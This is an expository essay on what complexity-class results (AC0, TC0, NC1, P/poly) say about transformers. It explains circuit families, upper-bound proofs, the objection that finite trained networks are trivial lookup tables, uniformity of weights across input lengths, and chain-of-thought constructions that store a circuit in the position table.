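# What complexity-class results about transformers say about a single trained network

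## What does it mean to say that transformers are in TC0?

The transformer is the neural-network design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Since around 2019, theorists have been trying to prove which problems it can and cannot solve, and their best-known result places it in a complexity class called TC0. A complexity class is the set of problems that some type of machine can solve within given limits on time, memory or hardware. TC0 is a small class that includes multiplication, division, sorting and majority votes. Most complexity theorists believe it excludes some tasks that seem only slightly harder, such as working out whether a nested logical formula is true, or tracking five objects through a long series of swaps.

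If they are right, a transformer that has to answer in a single pass cannot do these tasks for inputs of every length. But a deployed model has a fixed set of weights and a maximum input size, so it is unclear whether the result applies to it. That depends on what the theorems state, which takes a little circuit theory to explain.

### Circuits and circuit families

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates with no loops. Each gate computes a simple function (AND, OR, NOT) of the bits on its incoming wires, and a final gate outputs the answer, 0 or 1. The size of the circuit is the number of gates, and the depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth corresponds more closely to running time than size does, because gates that do not depend on one another's outputs can compute at the same time. A circuit of depth 4 therefore finishes in four steps, however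 many gates it has.

A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so it can only take bit strings of one length. To handle strings of different lengths, theorists use a circuit family, which is a sequence of circuits, one for each input length n. Each string goes to the circuit for its length. In this field, a "language" is a set of strings, and a family decides a language if it outputs 1 on exactly the strings in that set.

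*Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) gives a small example, the language of bit strings that contain the substring 11. For strings of five bits, four AND gates check the four neighbouring pairs, and one OR gate combines their outputs. For strings of n bits, the same design needs n−1 AND gates and one OR gate, so its size is n and its depth is 2 at every length. At a million bits, the OR gate has 999,999 inputs, which is allowed because gates in this setting may have any number of inputs.

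Constant depth and polynomial size together define the class AC0. "Constant depth" means that one number bounds the depth of every circuit in the family. "Polynomial size" means that for some constant c, the circuit for length n has at most n^c + c gates. Without the size condition, depth 3 would be enough for any language. For each n-bit string in the language, the circuit would have an AND gate that outputs 1 on that string alone, and an OR gate would join all these AND gates. This circuit is a lookup table, and it can need close to 2^n gates.

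### The classes and their order

TC0 has the same two conditions as AC0 and one more kind of gate, the majority gate, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Adding constant 0s or 1s to the inputs turns a majority gate into a threshold gate, which tests whether at least k of the other inputs are 1, for any chosen k. Threshold gates let a circuit count. For example, a circuit can use them to recognize PARITY, the set of strings with an odd number of 1s. For each odd k up to the input length n, one gate tests for at least k ones, another tests for at most k, and an AND gate joins the two. An OR gate then combines the results for all odd k. The circuit has depth 3 and size about 3n/2.

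In the early 1980s Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved that neither PARITY nor MAJORITY (whether the input has more 1s than 0s) is in AC0, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Both are in TC0, so this result proves that AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0.

The classes above TC0 need only short definitions. NC1 contains the languages of polynomial-size circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth may grow as log n. L contains what an ordinary step-by-step machine can decide with working memory proportional to log n, which is about enough to store a few positions in the input. NL is the same with guessing allowed: the machine accepts if some sequence of guesses leads to acceptance. P is everything decidable in polynomial time. In order:

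AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

(The step from NC1 to L assumes uniform families, in which one simple program can write out the circuit for every n.)

Only the first of these inclusions is known to be strict. Researchers expect most or all of the others to be strict too, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists even whether TC0 equals P as an open question. It would be very surprising if they were equal, because constant-depth circuits could then do everything that polynomial-time algorithms can.

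Most claims of the form "transformers cannot solve X" are uncertain for the same reason. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) uses the example of formulas such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1). A transformer can check that the brackets match, but deciding whether such a formula is true is complete for NC1, meaning that it is as hard as anything in NC1, so transformers cannot do it unless TC0 = NC1. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) gives another NC1-complete problem, which is to decide whether a list of rearrangements of five objects, applied in order, returns every object to where it started. A finite automaton solves this easily, one step at a time. Deciding whether a given grammar generates a given string is harder. That problem is complete for P, so the claim that transformers cannot solve it needs only the much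 safer assumption that TC0 ≠ P.

### What a transformer computes

The input is a string of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first step turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, by adding an embedding of the token to a second vector that depends on its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer the main operation is attention. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all by multiplication with weight matrices. The score s(i, j) is the dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j, scaled by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one,

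α(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / (exp s(i, 1) + … + exp s(i, n)),

and the result at position i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight α(i, j). Several such attention heads run side by side. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately, and the layer passes on n new vectors. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the output: the next token in a language model, or a yes or no when one studies the network as a decider of languages. In models that generate text, each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions.

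A forward pass is one run through a transformer's layers. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, and the number of layers stays the same as the input gets longer. So a transformer is much like a constant-depth circuit, and the theorems make this similarity precise.

### The upper bounds

The proofs make different assumptions about attention and precision, the number of bits that store each value. The weakest model has "unique hard" attention, in which each head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position, or the leftmost of these if there is a tie. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) proves that such transformers decide only languages in AC0. The proof places almost no restrictions on the rest of the network, whose internal values can be arbitrary mathematical objects produced by arbitrary functions.

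Real attention spreads its weight over many positions. If a head may average over tied positions, a head that weighs every position equally can compute the fraction of 1s in the input, and comparing that fraction with one half decides MAJORITY. AC0 circuits can't compute MAJORITY, so no AC0 bound can hold for this model. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith instead proved a TC0 bound, on the condition that the values are floating-point numbers, whose denominators are powers of two. They also showed that the bound fails if the values can be arbitrary fractions. A one-layer network could then represent a 1 at position i as one over the i-th prime and add these fractions, so that the denominator of the sum encodes the whole input. A feed-forward step that can compute any function could then decide any language, including undecidable ones. Nobody would build such a network, but the construction shows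 that a theorem about transformers has to limit either the numbers or the functions that act on them.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) limited both and dropped the restriction on attention. Every value in their model has at most c·log n bits, for some constant c, which is enough to store a position in the input but not enough to fit the whole input into one vector. (A fixed number of bits would be closer to real hardware, but an equal attention weight of 1/n would round to zero on long enough inputs.) They proved that any such transformer, including one with softmax attention, has an equivalent circuit family in L-uniform TC0, where a machine with memory logarithmic in n can write out the circuit for each input length.

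Later the same year, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) tightened the bound to DLOGTIME-uniform TC0, in which a machine can answer questions about a circuit's individual gates and wires in time proportional to log n. Their paper, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, translates the network into a sentence of first-order logic with an extra quantifier, "for at least half of the positions". The tighter bound implies at least one limit that doesn't depend on a conjecture. Log-precision transformers cannot compute the permanent of a matrix, which is given by the determinant's formula with every sign positive, because the permanent is provably outside DLOGTIME-uniform TC0.

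That still left open whether more precise arithmetic would let a transformer compute functions outside TC0. Chiang mostly answered this by showing that softmax transformers remain in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 even when their precision is polynomial in n, which is far more than log n. Transformers with averaging attention and rational weights remain there with no rounding at all, provided they have no layer normalisation (a rescaling step that most real models include). These results don't contradict the prime-number trick, because Chiang's networks have ordinary feed-forward layers, which cannot apply an arbitrary function to the number the network has built up.

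| Theorem | Attention | The same for every n | May grow with n | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | unique hard | layers, heads, alphabet | values of any kind; position vectors may depend on n | AC0, non-uniform |
| Merrill and colleagues | averaging over ties | layers, heads, length of vectors | size of each value, as log n | TC0, non-uniform |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, *The Parallelism Tradeoff* | any, including softmax | layers, heads, alphabet | precision, as log n | L-uniform TC0 |
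| Merrill and Sabharwal, *A Logic* | softmax | weights, layers, heads | precision, as log n | DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 |
| Chiang | softmax | weights, layers, heads | precision, polynomially | DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 |

The number of layers stays constant in every row, but the width of the vectors can grow. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that constant-depth transformers stay in L-uniform TC0 even when both width and precision grow polynomially with n.

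All of these are upper bounds, which put transformers inside a class without implying that a transformer can do everything in it. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that there are AC0 languages that no transformer with unique hard attention decides. For softmax attention with log precision, the bound is essentially tight, but only if the vectors may get longer as the input does.

### Why constant depth is enough

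The proof in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* replaces each step of the network with a small circuit, mostly using the lookup table described earlier. A table for n bits needs up to 2^n rows, which is too many, but a table for c·log n bits needs only 2^(c·log n) = n^c, which is polynomial in n. Any function of a few log-precision values therefore has a circuit of polynomial size and depth 3.

Start with the embedding. At each position it is a function of one token and one position number, so a lookup table handles it at depth 3. Next come the attention scores. Each score depends on two vectors, a table of n^(2c) rows covers it, and the n² copies for all pairs of positions sit side by side without adding depth. (In this construction the exponential of the softmax is already part of the score.)

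The next step is to add up n scores to get the denominator of the softmax. A table for this sum would again be exponentially large, because the sum depends on all n scores at once. AC0 is also no longer enough at this step, but threshold circuits can add n numbers in a constant depth, which we write as d⊕. This is a classical result. Dividing each score by the total and multiplying by the vector at that position depends on only a few short values, so a table does it at depth 3. Adding up the n weighted vectors takes depth d⊕ again, and the feed-forward network is one more table.

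One layer therefore has depth 3 + d⊕ + 3 + d⊕ + 3, or 9 + 2d⊕, and a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d. For a hundred layers, the depth is 903 + 200d⊕ however many tokens the input has, though the circuit's size grows with the input. To show that the circuit family is also uniform, Merrill and Sabharwal describe a machine that prints the circuit by looping over layers, positions and table rows, with counters that fit in logarithmic memory.

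With unique hard attention, each head picks out one position, so the circuit has to find a maximum rather than add up n numbers. Finding a maximum takes only pairwise comparisons, which AC0 can do. Even when the model puts no limit on the length of its values, the circuit can replace them with short labels, because there are few possible values. Before the first layer, their number is at most about n times the size of the alphabet. The value at a position after a layer depends on the old value there and on one old value for each head, so if there are N possible values before a layer with H heads, there are at most N^(H+1) after it. After a fixed number of layers the count is still polynomial in n, so the circuit can compute with labels of O(log n) bits, even if the values themselves are real numbers with infinitely many digits.

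The polynomial size bound in the log-precision proof is useless as an estimate of the circuit an actual model would need. In that proof, c·log n bits must hold a whole vector. A vector of 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes 16,000 bits, and a score depends on two vectors, so the lookup table for one score would have 2^32,000 rows. This counts as polynomial because c is fixed while n goes to infinity. A circuit that did the multiplications directly would be far smaller. Chiang's proof takes this approach, since at polynomial precision the tables would be exponentially large. It shows that TC0 contains each arithmetic operation a transformer uses: sums and products of n numbers, division, comparison, and square roots and exponentials computed with truncated Taylor series. A constant number of these operations in a row is still in TC0.

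### What the theorem quantifies over

The log-precision theorem is that every transformer T of the stated kind can be matched by a uniform family of threshold circuits C₁, C₂, C₃, …, with one circuit for each input length. Cₙ gives the same answer as T on every input of length n. It has depth at most D and at most n^k + k gates, where the constants D and k may depend on T but not on n.

The theorem implies that if a language is outside uniform TC0, every transformer of this kind gives the wrong answer on some string. It must make errors at infinitely many lengths, because if it made errors at only finitely many, a few extra gates could correct them and the resulting circuit family would still be in uniform TC0. The theorem doesn't give the length at which the errors begin, so a transformer could be perfect up to a billion tokens. It also doesn't give their frequency. One wrong answer among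 the 2^n binary strings of length n counts as failure at that length, so a network that is right on almost every input anyone would ever try is compatible with the theorem. The theorem also covers only a single forward pass that ends in a definite answer. Merrill and Sabharwal note that predicting one next token fits their model, but a decoder that conditions on its own earlier output does not.

The paper's negative results hold for "large enough" n, and it notes that log-precision transformers may easily solve the same problems when n is small. The results also concern exact solutions. For some problems, separate proofs show that even an approximate answer is hard to compute, so the limit extends to approximation. For the others, the limit applies only to a transformer that has to be right every time.

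## Does any single finite network belong trivially to every class?

The theorems above describe what happens as the input length n goes to infinity, but a deployed model has a maximum input length. A model with a context window of 131,072 tokens and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens (both 2^17, a realistic size) can receive only finitely many inputs. If it answers yes or no after one forward pass, its fixed weights determine the answer to each. The objection is that every finite set of inputs belongs to every class from AC0 to P, so a theorem that places the model in TC0 gives no information about it.

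The same argument applies to the tasks. Tracking five objects through a series of swaps is NC1-complete only when the series can be of any length, and only finitely many series fit in the model's context window. An objector can therefore accept that TC0 ≠ NC1 and still deny that this limits what the model can do.

### Why a finite function is in AC0

Let N be the maximum number of tokens, and let the language be the set of inputs for which the model outputs yes. Each token takes 17 bits, so an input of n tokens becomes a string of 17n bits. For each such length up to 17N, the circuit is the lookup table from the previous section. It has depth 2 if NOT gates on the input wires don't count toward depth, which is a common convention, and depth 3 if they do. For every other length, the circuit always outputs 0.

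These circuits form a family whose depth never exceeds 3. Its size is polynomial because the definition requires only some constant c such that the circuit for length n has at most n^c + c gates. Setting c to the size of the largest table satisfies this, however large that table is. The family is also uniform, since a machine that writes out the circuits can store the finitely many tables in its program. So the language is in uniform AC0, and therefore in TC0, NC1, L, NL and P.

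The set of inputs of at most N tokens to which the model answers yes is regular, which means that a finite automaton can decide it. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads its input once, from left to right. This one has a state for every string of at most N tokens, and each new token moves it to the state for the longer string. If a token arrives after the Nth, the automaton moves to a rejecting state and stays there. Otherwise, when the input ends, it accepts if the model answers yes to the string it has reached.

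This proof works for any device with finitely many possible inputs and doesn't depend on layers or attention. Complexity theorists take the result for granted. Liu (2025) writes in *Perfect diffusion is TC0* that the theory studies circuit families because any single circuit is equivalent to a lookup table. In 1965 Alan Cobham proposed axioms for the efficiently computable functions. In the version that Aaronson (2011) presents in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the first axiom includes every function that is nonzero on only finitely many inputs.

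### Finite functions, large constants and idealised networks

People who object that real models are finite don't always have this argument in mind. The argument is purely logical and holds for every N, so no measurement or better theorem could weaken it.

Some objections to applying complexity classes to a single network are about constants. Aaronson compares a polynomial algorithm that takes n^10,000 steps with an exponential one that takes 1.00000001^n. The exponential algorithm is faster until n reaches about 31 trillion. Similarly, a transformer's first failure at a task outside uniform TC0 could come at an input length far beyond its context window. Whether it does depends on constants that vary by task, and a theorem that gives them explicitly could settle the question.

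Others doubt that the theorem applies to the trained model at all. The theorem's transformer has a vector for every position, and its precision may grow with the length of the input, whereas a trained model may store its values in 16 bits and have no position vectors past the end of its window. To remove this doubt, someone has to show that the theorem covers the model's arithmetic and position scheme. Explicit constants wouldn't be enough.

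Someone who expects a model to evaluate any logical formula that fits in its window, in a single forward pass, has to hold that TC0 = NC1, that the window is too short for the limit to matter, or that the model is not the kind of network that the theorem covers. Someone who says only that the model is finite hasn't committed to any of these. Aaronson sets out a similar choice for people who expect quantum computers never to be faster in practice. They can hold that quantum mechanics is wrong, that equally fast classical algorithms exist, or that the overheads of quantum computing are too large.

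### What the table would take

An input that fills the window has 17 × 131,072 = 2,228,224 bits, so there are 2^2,228,224 full-length inputs, a number with more than 670,000 digits. A table that stores a one-bit answer for each input would need that many bits. Aaronson cites an estimate from cosmology that no observable process can involve more than about 10^122 bits. With this vocabulary, a table for inputs 24 tokens long would exceed that limit.

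A real network has perhaps a trillion weights, too few to store the table, and it must use those same weights to answer every input. Counting arguments show that most tables of this size can't be computed by any network of feasible size, but some can. Knowing that a network is finite doesn't help us tell which ones can, and that is what people wanted to know when they asked what transformers can compute.

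The size of the table also doesn't indicate how hard the function is. The table for whether a full-length input has an odd number of 1s is as large as any other, but the threshold circuit in the previous section computes this function with about 3.3 million gates.

Aaronson uses a table of this kind in an argument about the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by exchanging typed messages. People decide that they are dealing with another mind after a limited exchange, which he generously caps at 10^20 bits. A table that listed every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable next reply for each, would pass the test. Because the table is finite, even a finite automaton could implement it. He concludes that anyone who argues that a computer cannot pass has to claim that passing would take an astronomical amount of time or memory, or an astronomically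 long program, rather than that it is flatly impossible. Claims about what a transformer cannot do within its context window likewise have to be about the size, depth or precision that the task requires.

### Laptops and chess

The usual reply to the finiteness objection is that it proves too much, because it applies equally to ordinary computers. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds about 137 billion bits, so its memory has at most 2^(137 billion) states, which makes the laptop a finite automaton. Strictly speaking, it can't check whether brackets match when they may be nested to any depth, because no finite automaton can. Programmers still treat the laptop as a general-purpose computer and describe a sorting program as taking time proportional to n log n, which gives them a good idea of how long the next list will take. They can predict very little from describing the laptop as a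 finite automaton, except that a program left running without new input must eventually halt or repeat itself.

The essay *Where is GPT in the Chomsky Hierarchy?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. Its author accepts that a model with a finite context window can only produce n-gram languages, in which the next word depends on a limited number of earlier words, but calls the point "cheeky". By that logic, the author argues, humans are finite-state machines too, because a brain's molecules have only finitely many possible arrangements if space is discrete. The author then grants the model an infinite context window and asks what it could do.

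Chess is the other standard example. Aaronson estimates that a program could find perfect moves on an ordinary board in roughly 10^60 steps. That number is a constant, so chess is solvable in constant time. To get a more informative answer, theorists let the board grow. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981), in *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n*, proved that deciding who can force a win from a given position on an n×n board is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. P is provably smaller than EXP, so this problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. This result offers some explanation of why nobody has found a quick rule for perfect play.

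The number of possible moves wouldn't explain this, because even a moderate game of nim can have more of them than chess, as Fraenkel later pointed out. In nim, two players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and in the usual version whoever takes the last object wins. An easy rule determines who can win. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one under another, the player to move can force a win exactly when some column contains an odd number of 1s. As finite games, chess and nim are both very large tables, and the difference between them appears only in their unbounded versions.

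Aaronson argues from experience that a theorem about n×n boards can help explain the 8×8 board. Constants large enough to reverse an asymptotic comparison have turned out to be rare, so he thinks an asymptotic result has explanatory force "until proven otherwise". He doesn't consider the matter settled, and says we still need a philosophical analysis of how a finite number of observations could support or refute an asymptotic claim. His experience is also mostly with algorithms that people designed to work at every input length. It is weaker evidence about trained networks, because training finds their weights from examples of limited length.

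### Who chooses the infinite version?

Another problem with the chess analogy is that the rules of ordinary chess don't define an n×n version. Someone has to decide what grows with the board, and the complexity depends on that decision.

| What grows | Deciding who can force a win |
|---|---|
| nothing: the board stays 8×8 | constant time |
| the board, with at most 32 pieces | in P |
| the board and the number of pieces, with a polynomial limit on the number of moves | PSPACE-complete |
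| the board and the number of pieces, with no limit on moves | EXP-complete |

With 32 pieces, each on one of n² squares or off the board, there are at most (n²+1)^32 arrangements for each choice of piece types. That number is polynomial in n, and a program can work backwards through all the arrangements from the checkmates. Aaronson credits the PSPACE result to James Storer, where PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The result's limit on moves is arguably closer to real chess, where a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. But nobody has proved that P ≠ PSPACE, so the hardness of this version of chess depends again on an unproved assumption.

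A trained network leaves even more room for choice, because its answers on inputs of up to N tokens are compatible with any behaviour on longer ones. If it answers no to everything longer, the language is regular and in AC0. If the same weights run on longer inputs, with position vectors and precision extended as the theorems require, the language is in TC0. If it answers yes to an input of n > N tokens exactly when the nth Turing machine halts, the language is undecidable. All three versions agree with the trained model on every input it will ever receive. The finite function therefore has no complexity class of its own, and both the objector who puts it in AC0 and the theorist who puts it in TC0 have chosen an extension.

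Aaronson faces the same difficulty in choosing an extension when he asks what it takes to know the answer to a single question, such as whether 432,150 is composite. This question is an instance of both "is this large number composite?", which people find hard, and "is this large number ending in 0 composite?", which they find easy. He suggests looking for a general problem that covers the question and that the person has a fast method for, then asking whether the person recognises the question as a case of it. The right extension then depends on how the person gets the answer.

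A similar test seems right for networks. If a model evaluates formulas by a method that would work at any length, running the same weights on longer inputs is a sensible way to extend it, and the TC0 theorem is then about something the model really does. If the model relies on a mix of memorised cases and shortcuts that happen to cover its training lengths, that extension is much more artificial. When all the model's answers are right, we can't tell from them which case we have. We would have to look inside the network or, if its design allows, run it on longer inputs.

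The choice is often easier for tasks, because the rules of multiplication, sorting and formula evaluation already cover inputs of every length. But Aaronson doubts that it makes sense to extend the Turing test to arbitrarily long conversations, because its definition includes human judges, whose capacity for conversation is finite. Much of what people ask of language models is more like the Turing test than like multiplication. A request to improve the tone of a letter, for example, belongs to no obvious infinite family, so it is hard to see what a class result could imply about it.

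### The smallest network that can do the task

A discussion on the forum LessWrong produced a version of the class claims that doesn't require extending the network infinitely. The discussion followed the post *LLMs and computation complexity*, whose author had run some tests on GPT-4. The post argued that a language model does the same amount of computation for every token it produces, so it can't solve a computationally hard problem in one step. One example was applying SHA1, a function that scrambles text into a fixed-length code, 500 times in a row to the string "abc123". The author thought success was impossible because it would mean that all problems could be solved in constant time.

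One commenter replied that this doesn't follow. Applying SHA1 500 times to a short string takes a fixed amount of computation, and a large enough transformer could have a circuit for it in its weights. It does follow that each model has some problem size beyond which it fails. The author conceded the point, comparing it to multiplying numbers up to 20 in one's head and needing paper for larger ones. But the author still doubted that training could ever find the weights for SHA1, because a nearly correct version of SHA1 gives completely wrong outputs, so training can't approach the correct version gradually.

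The post also reported that GPT-4 squared a 3×3 matrix correctly when it wrote out its working, and got every entry wrong when it didn't. Squaring a 3×3 matrix takes 27 multiplications and 18 additions, and even squaring an n×n matrix is in TC0, because products and sums of n numbers are. The TC0 bound therefore gives no reason to expect a failure at any size, and the wrong entries were evidence about GPT-4 in particular.

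Another commenter proposed treating the computation per token as a function of the model's size. One could then ask how large a network must be to solve instances of size N from a given class. If the known bounds were too loose to answer this, one might still show that no economically feasible model could solve instances of size N or more.

The proposal has to name a task, because every class contains easy problems as well as hard ones (the problem whose answer is always no is in P). For a given task and number of layers, let s(N) be the number of weights in the smallest transformer that is right on every input of up to N tokens. s(N) always exists, because a wide enough transformer could implement the lookup table. Any model with the same number of layers and fewer than s(N) weights must get some input of at most N tokens wrong, however it was trained.

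Class results constrain only the growth of s(N). Liu notes that families of transformers with bounded depth and polynomial width stay in TC0. So if no TC0 family can do a task, no polynomial can bound s(N) for networks with a constant number of layers and slowly growing precision. This doesn't give a value for s(131,072). The result also allows the smallest network for 1,000 tokens to have nothing in common with the smallest for 2,000, whereas a trained model has to use the same weights for both.

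## Do the theorems allow different weights for each input length?

A trained model uses the same weights on 1,000 tokens as on 2,000. Many of the best-known theorems about transformers don't require this, because they are about transformer families, which have one network for each input length, as a circuit family has one circuit for each length. How much we can conclude about a trained model from such a theorem depends on how much the networks in the family may differ.

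### What grows with the input

In most constructions, the network's width or precision has to grow with the input length n, because the network must tell its positions apart. Giving each of n positions its own label takes about log n bits per position. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* defines a transformer's volume as the width of its vectors times the precision of each entry, so with these labels the volume must grow at least as fast as log n. If the precision is fixed, the width must grow, and a wider network has larger weight matrices. A theorem that keeps the precision fixed and gives every position its own label therefore can't be about one set of weights.

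Real networks have far more bits per vector than they need to give each position its own label. A vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each has 131,072 bits, and labelling every position in a window of 131,072 tokens takes 17 bits. The volume has to grow only because the theorems cover every input length n.

The position vectors may also depend on n, so that position 5 of 10 gets a different vector from position 5 of 1,000. Some theorems let the softmax temperature τ depend on n too. The softmax divides every attention score by τ before taking the exponential, so a smaller τ concentrates the attention on the highest-scoring positions. Other theorems add padding after the input, often n^c blank tokens for some constant c, to give the network more positions to compute in. Padding is the easiest of these changes to make to a real model, since it doesn't change the weights.

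### Non-uniform, L-uniform and fully uniform families

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, give the networks in a family the most freedom. In their definition, transformers solve a problem if, for some number of layers that stays the same throughout,

for each n there are weights θₙ such that the network with weights θₙ gives the right answer on every input of length n.

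The weights θₙ include the table of position vectors. The family of networks is non-uniform, so θₙ and θₙ₊₁ need not be related, and each network has to be correct only on inputs of its own length.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, sought a middle ground between this and a single network by requiring one procedure to produce the whole family. A family is L-uniform if two Turing machines, each with working memory proportional to log n, can produce it. The first machine receives a string of n ones and outputs all the weights and biases of the network for length n. The second receives the same string and a position i, and outputs the vector for position i. A machine's output doesn't count toward its memory, so it can write out a network far larger than it could store.

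In a fully uniform family, the first machine outputs the same weights for every n, and a single scheme supplies the position vectors. The definition then becomes:

there are weights θ such that, for each n, the network with weights θ gives the right answer on every input of length n.

The wording is almost the same as before, but now the choice of weights comes before the choice of length.

*Theory of Neural Language Models*, by Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany. Chiang made the distinction slightly differently there. He used "parameter-uniformity" for networks whose parameters don't depend on n, although other things about them might, and contrasted them with set-ups where the parameters also depend on n. Many of the ideas in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* began in the seminar's working group on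 uniformity, whose members included Chiang, Merrill and Sabharwal.

### A transformer family for the halting problem

If the weights can vary with input length without restriction, transformer families can decide languages that no computer program can. One example is the set of strings 1^N (N ones in a row) for which the Nth Turing machine, in some fixed ordering, eventually halts. No program can decide this language, because such a program would solve the halting problem. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* uses this example to show that non-uniform circuit families are unrealistically powerful, and it also applies to transformers.

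If the alphabet contains only the symbol 1, there is exactly one string of each length, so the network for length N has to be correct on only one input. We can set all its weights to zero except for one bias in the output layer, which is positive if the Nth machine halts and negative if it doesn't. The resulting family of networks decides the language. Each network exists and is about as simple as a network can be, but we have no general method for finding the sign of its bias.

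An L-uniform family can't decide whether the Nth Turing machine halts. If it could, we could solve the halting problem by running the first machine to get the weights, the second to get the position vectors, and then the network.

Fixing the weights is not enough if other parts of the network can vary freely with input length. Suppose the vector for position N has an entry that is 1 if the Nth machine halts and 0 if it doesn't. One set of weights could then copy that entry to the output and give the correct answer at every length. The definition of L-uniformity therefore needs a second machine, which restricts the position vectors. A temperature that changes with n could encode the same bit, so *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* requires the temperature to be as easy to compute as the rest of the network.

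### A circuit in the position table

The main theorem of Li and colleagues relies heavily on the freedom to change the position vectors for each input length. It concerns chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate tokens and reads them back before it answers. If a language has a circuit family with T(n) gates, where T is a polynomial, then transformers with two layers, fixed precision and vectors of length proportional to log n can decide it by generating T(n) tokens.

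If T may be any polynomial, constant-depth transformers of this kind decide exactly the languages in P/poly, the class of languages that have polynomial-size circuit families with no uniformity condition. P/poly contains everything in P as well as the halting language above.

The proof turns the circuit into a list of instructions. The n inputs are numbered from 1 to n, and the gates from n+1 upward, so that every gate comes after the gates it depends on. The circuit needs only AND and NOT gates. The transformer's first generated token is the value of gate n+1, its second is the value of gate n+2, and so on until the last gate, whose value is the answer.

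When the network is about to write the value of gate i, the last token it has is at position i−1. So the vector for position i−1 contains the instructions for gate i, which are the type of the gate and the addresses of its two inputs. It also contains the position's own address, so that later positions can find it. For the circuit that computes "not x₁, and x₂", the table looks like this:

| Position | Token at this position | Instructions for the next token |
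|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | none |
| 2 | x₂ | NOT of position 1 |
| 3 | value of gate 3 | AND of positions 2 and 3 |
| 4 | value of gate 4, the answer | none |

On the input 01, the network at position 2 reads the 0 at position 1 and writes a 1. At position 3, it reads the 1s at positions 2 and 3 and writes a 1, which is correct.

Each token takes one forward pass through the two layers. The attention in the first layer fetches the value u at the first address, and the attention in the second layer fetches the value v at the second address. The feed-forward network in the second layer then computes

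relu(1 − u − c) + relu(u + v + c − 2),

where relu turns negative numbers into zero and c is 0 for a NOT gate and 1 for an AND gate. If c = 0, the second term is always zero and the result is 1 − u, which is NOT. If c = 1, the first term is always zero and the result is 1 only when u and v are both 1, which is AND.

The difficult part is making attention find exactly one address when the precision is fixed and the addresses keep getting longer. Li and colleagues do this with arithmetic that rounds any sum above the largest representable number, B, down to B, and any sum below −B up to −B. Five bits per number are enough, with one for the sign, two before the binary point and two after it, so B = 3.75.

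The attention score compares two addresses bit by bit. For each bit, it adds B if the addresses agree and subtracts B if they differ, then subtracts B again. The running total starts at 0 and cannot fall below −B, which is −3.75 here. While the bits agree, the total rises to B and returns to 0. The first disagreement takes it to −B, and every later bit leaves it there, because an agreement raises it only to 0 before the next subtraction. The final score is therefore 0 at the right address and −3.75 everywhere else. Since e^0 = 1 and e^−3.75 is about 0.02, which rounds to zero, all the attention goes to the right position, however many bits an address has.

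The position table therefore stores the entire circuit. The attention and feed-forward weights depend on how many bits an address has but not on which gates are connected, so they would be the same for any other circuit of the same size. For a circuit with 1,000 inputs and a million gates, an address has 20 bits and each vector has 66 entries. The position table then has about 66 million entries, while the two layers together have about 50,000 weights.

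The network is much like a small computer that runs whatever program someone loads into it, and the theorem lets us load a new program for every input length n. The network for 1,000 bits doesn't have to work on 999 bits. Given 999 bits, it would compute its first token from the vector for position 999, which has no gate in it because the 1,000th input bit was supposed to come next.

For each problem in P, there is also a transformer that solves it with the same weights at every input length, using polynomially many intermediate tokens. In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, whose rules don't change with the input length.

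Li and colleagues also prove that transformers without chain of thought, given polynomially wide vectors and log precision, decide exactly the languages in non-uniform TC0. The vectors are wide enough to hold the value of every gate in the circuit, and the feed-forward layers evaluate the circuit one level at a time. This time the circuit is mostly in the feed-forward weights, but they too change with the input length n.

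### Do longer inputs get new weights in practice?

Li and colleagues defend their definition in an appendix. They say it is unclear whether using a different transformer for each input length is impractical, because nobody has scaled inputs to arbitrary length to find out whether models would have to keep growing. They add that developers commonly use larger models for longer inputs. A GPT-style model with a learned position table also needs more parameters whenever its maximum length increases, because each new position needs its own vector.

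They also describe how to remove the most extreme consequences, by requiring that a Turing machine generate the weights from n. They leave the machine's time limit implicit, but it has to be polynomial. Transformers with polynomially many intermediate tokens then solve exactly the problems in P instead of P/poly. They can no longer decide the halting language, but the conclusion about the benefits of chain of thought still holds.

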